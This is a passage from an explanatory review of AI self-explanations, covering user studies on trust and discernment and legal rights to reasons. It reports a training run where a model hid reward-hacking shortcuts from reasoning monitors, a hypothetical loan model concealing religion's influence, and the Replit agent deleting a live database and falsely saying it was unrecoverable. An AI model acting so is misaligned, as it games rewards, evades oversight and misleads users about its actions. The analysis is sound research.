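The methods above compare a model's account with something researchers measured, but a reward or penalty that depends only on the account's wording can make a model less open. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task properly was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

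Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

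The same thing could happen with explanations written for users. If a bank penalised its model for citing an applicant's religion, the model might stop citing religion but still take it into account. The table compares such a penalty with the reward Cheah and colleagues used.

| | Penalty for mentioning religion | Reward for matching measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Religion changed the decision, and the explanation mentions it | Penalty | Reward |
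| Religion changed the decision, but the explanation omits it | No penalty | No reward |
| Religion made no difference, but the explanation mentions it | Penalty | No reward |
| Religion made no difference, and the explanation omits it | No penalty | Reward |

Under the penalty, silence is always the safest choice. Under the reward, silence pays only when religion made no difference.

The reward still covers only the factors that someone has tested. A model could learn to report when a teacher's opinion influenced its decision but not when religion did. This is a serious possibility because training on one kind of edit transfers only weakly to others. The reward also doesn't cover factors that influenced a decision without reversing it.

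The reward also doesn't check whether the explanation describes the factor's role correctly. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Llama is asked what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to another, in which Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer and doesn't mention that the inserted word changed it, but it earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially".

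### Are the trained explanations any use to a layperson?

None of the five training studies reports a readability score or a test with lay readers. Li and colleagues expect their approach to make explanations more accessible to non-experts but did not test this. Doi and colleagues leave tests with people to future work, including tests of whether the improved explanations help anyone predict the model's answers. Their one-word explanations are easy to read, but a rejected borrower who sees only "debt" would not learn how much debt was too much.

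After training with the reward for matching measured influence, models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no edit. Cheah and colleagues suggest that shorter explanations reduce the risk of a wrong mention but may also leave out context that people need. They did not measure how plausible the explanations were or whether people preferred them.

Zeng and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to use models' reports to improve prompts and find ways to make a model misbehave. The reports suggested some useful ideas, but the effects were small and depended on the setting. People doing this work can run the model again to check its reports, which a patient or loan applicant usually cannot do.

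## Do self-explanations help non-experts judge or contest a decision?

A loan applicant who reads a model's explanation for turning her down may understand it, and it may make her trust the bank's system. She could still be unable to tell whether the decision was sound, or what to say to the bank to get it changed. Studies often measure one of these four outcomes (understanding, trust, ability to judge the decision and ability to contest it) and draw conclusions about another.

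| Outcome | What it would mean for the applicant | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | She can restate the reasons in her own words. | Ask questions about the content. |
| Trusting the system | She believes that the decision was sound. | Ask for ratings of trust or confidence. |
| Telling right from wrong | She accepts sound decisions and doubts unsound ones. | Compare how often readers accept right and wrong answers. |
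| Knowing what to dispute | She can name a fact or a reason that the bank should look at again. | Give readers decisions with a known flaw and see whether they find it. |

Asking for a simpler reading level can help with the first of these but not necessarily with the rest. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Most of the experiments below use exam questions or factual claims instead of loan decisions, because researchers need to know which answers are right to tell whether readers accepted wrong ones.

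### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that participants would struggle to check. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems, each with an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and each correct judgement earned an extra 25 cents.

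The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning the model had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust.

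| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

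Compared with showing only the answer, adding a one-sided argument raised readers' acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Adding arguments for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. Readers who saw both sides accepted 57% of answers overall, the same share as readers who saw only the answer, so the arguments had not simply made them more suspicious.

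Palod and colleagues summarise the results more harshly than these figures justify. By their own definition, false trust was highest with the answer alone, yet they write that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with that condition. The figures also suggest that readers learned something from these explanations, which they call "persuasive but not informative". The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers (the first column minus the second) was 6 points with the answer alone, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the full reasoning or the arguments for and against.

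These gaps are themselves uncertain. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so each gap has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. The significance tests compare every other group with the readers who saw both sides, and never compare the one-sided argument with the answer alone. A rough calculation fills the hole. For wrong answers, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% has a standard error of

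√(0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 96 + 0.580 × 0.420 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.071

or 7 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. The rise for right answers is just large enough to be significant by the same method, though the method treats the four judgements that each person made as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

Two of the published comparisons on acceptance and accuracy reach significance. Readers' odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high when they saw the one-sided argument as when they saw both sides (*p* = 0.017), and they made fewer correct judgements when they saw the answer alone than when they saw both sides (*p* = 0.032). But the researchers ran 12 such comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that number. Showing readers arguments for and against an answer looks promising, but the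 evidence that it helps is weak.

The experiment also didn't test self-explanations, because DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments about them. For the one-sided version, V3 was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The results therefore show how people react to persuasive text about an answer, not how faithfully a model explains itself. The arguments against an answer also didn't have to contain a real objection. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3 listed errors that someone might make, such as mistaking an even function for an odd one.

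### More confidence, little more discernment

Readers can also rate how likely an answer is to be right, which gives a finer measure of whether they can tell good answers from bad. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings from 301 people. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. Each model explained its answer after choosing it, so these were post-hoc self-explanations.

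To score the ratings, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one got the higher rating. Suppose a reader gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations barely conveyed.

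A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with the long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Readers judged the model's answers more accurately when the confidence expressed in its explanations matched its internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues had collected explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how sure the model was, and then looked only at cases where the wording happened to fit the probability. Readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they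 doubted the model's.

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78% and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51).

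Explanations also left people with fewer follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer with neither an explanation nor links to sources, 71% of readers' responses included a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%. This matters for contesting decisions because an applicant who feels satisfied has no reason to ask the bank anything.

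Confidence can rise after an explanation even when accuracy hardly does, as Hong and Roth found. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at 49% when they saw its explanation, which was either written or a heatmap. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly moved after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

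### When readers can check the argument

The same researchers got a very different result with logical reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were correct. The students got 48.5% right when they saw only the answers and 72.5% when they also saw ChatGPT's explanations. Copying every answer would have scored 60%.

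| What students saw besides the answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Six in ten of the AI's answers were right, so greater agreement with right answers accounts for 16 of the 24 points gained (0.6 × 26.7). Better recovery from wrong answers accounts for the other 8 (0.4 × 20). The explanations therefore helped students catch the AI's mistakes, though students still missed more than half of them.

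It probably helped the students that the prompt had asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on every answer option and how it related to the argument in the question. A student could compare the options with one another and with the passage, and might notice that the case for a rejected option was better. In that respect, the explanations are more like the two-sided arguments in the exam study than the one-sided ones.

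Another is that everything needed to check a logic question is on the page. A reader who is told that an option confuses a cause with an effect can check this against the passage. Explanations of the visual puzzles were harder to check because readers had to turn sentences about shapes and positions back into a picture. When Cohen and colleagues gave such puzzles to another 100 people, written explanations brought no significant gain over the answer alone. Readers of those explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

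Being able to check the argument may not explain the contrast. The explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. Each group had only 20 people, all students, and the researchers did not test how well the students read English. If some found the law-school passages hard, a plain restatement of each option could have helped with the reading as much as with the logic.

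In the exam study, people said before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who thought they could with more time judged correctly 61% of the time with the one-sided argument and 47% with the answer alone. Those who said they could not solve it at all were right 51% and 47% of the time. The two-sided arguments and the full reasoning also helped the first group more than the second, but the summary helped it less. People who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80% of the time with no explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. The groups are small and based on people's own ratings, but the results fit the idea that explanations are most useful to people who could nearly manage without them.

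Kim and colleagues found an error that readers could catch without expertise. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Readers agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time in those cases, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most people missed or ignored the contradiction, even in a text of fewer than 180 words.

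#### Evidence beside the explanation

A reader who can't judge an argument may still be able to check its sources. Links to sources reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78% to 68% when Theta gave no explanation, and from 83% to 77% when it gave one. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked found the right answer more often than those who didn't (37% against 24%), though they may already have been more careful.

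People look at evidence far more when it is on the same page. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people with no fact-checking expertise assessed eight claims with an AI's help. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others neither.

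One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The system judged this false, and according to the explanation of the verdict, the claim came from a misquotation. The original text warned only about badly placed windmills and said that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader could find that passage in the document.

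Only three of the 208 people opened no documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the system's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, 36% used it when given no explanation, 39% when given an explanation of the verdict, and 32% when given an explanation of the uncertainty. Declining to use a verdict meant asking for more research, so these figures measure caution more than knowledge of the right answer.

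Participants checked less when they had an explanation. Only 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Checking less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and the researchers had tidied them up. It could do harm if explanations quote selectively, as Warren and colleagues note. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants were too easily impressed by statistics, which they took as a sign that a source was respectable.

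In all these cases, readers can check the argument or the evidence to find out whether the answer is right, but not how the model reached it. The passage about windmills supports the verdict whether or not it influenced the model. This hardly matters for a factual claim, because the reader wants to know about windmills. But a declined loan applicant has no document she can check to find out whether she should have been given the loan, so she depends much more on the explanation accurately describing what counted against her.

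### Taking a justification for an account of the process

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its replies as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some were persuaded by the step-by-step layout of the maths replies, and others by citations. Three people, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected the idea. One said ChatGPT had been trained to produce answers that look like explanations because people find those useful.

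The exam study found the same confusion on a larger scale. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked readers whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers of the one-sided argument said yes 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided arguments, 64% for the summary and 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the one-sided argument was written by a different model, which had seen only the question and the answer. The full reasoning came from the model that had answered, though it too may not be a faithful record. These ratings are strong evidence that readers cannot recognise a faithful explanation by how helpful it feels.

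Readers who said the full reasoning had helped were less accurate in judging the answers. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, while readers who said it had not helped accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The problems themselves may explain part of this difference, since a model is more likely to write muddled reasoning when it is getting something wrong, and readers can treat the muddle as a warning.

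Presenting language models as machines may help people judge their answers slightly better. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who watched the "machines" video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves.

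Outside the laboratory, a false account can cause someone to lose their work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told him that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

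The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is easy to understand, and a person who had just deleted a database might well say the same, but Lemkin could not check it or act on it. The claim about recovery mattered more, and he could refute it only because he could test it without relying on the agent. One incident can't show how often such accounts are wrong, but it does show how believing one can harm a user.

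### What the law asks for

Unlike Lemkin, a person turned down by a bank or a phone company usually can't press a button to find out, so the law gives them a right to reasons.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what those reasons must contain in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check had worked, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

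The Court held that such a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to understand and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

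The word "actually" means that a merely plausible explanation is not enough. A procedure description like the ones Gemini wrote, with steps that any competent assessor might follow, could be clear enough and still not meet this requirement. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to an edit test on the person's own case. A model can say which changes to the data would have led to a different result, but the changed case still has to be run, because the small changes that models proposed in the study by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues often failed to reverse the prediction.

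Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a further right. It applies when a company or public body makes a decision that significantly affects someone and bases it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The model itself is a poor source for an account of its role, because it has no information about whether a bank officer followed its recommendation, overruled it or never read it.

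In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that copied "short time in job" from its model's explanation into a rejection letter would therefore need other evidence that this was a factor in the decision.

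| Demand | What could show that an explanation meets it |
|---|---|
| The person can understand it (EU) | Trying it on ordinary readers |
| It describes the procedure actually applied (EU) | Tests of the model, such as edits to many similar applications |
| It states correctly what different data would have changed (one option in the EU) | Running the application again with those data |
| It describes the system's role in the decision (EU, Article 86) | The bank's own records |
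| It gives the principal reasons accurately (US) | Edit tests, or a scoring method whose factors are known |

A self-explanation alone gives a reader direct evidence only about whether it is understandable, and the model's own assessment is not the best measure of whether others can follow it.

These rights exist largely to help people know what to dispute, but none of the experiments above measured whether readers did. The form of the reasons probably matters. Under the US commentary, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a letter can list only "length of employment". An applicant could check whether the bank had the right starting date, but she would not learn how long she needed to have been in the job. A statement that the bank would have approved her after 12 months would tell her, provided someone had tested this by rerunning her application with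 12 months of employment.
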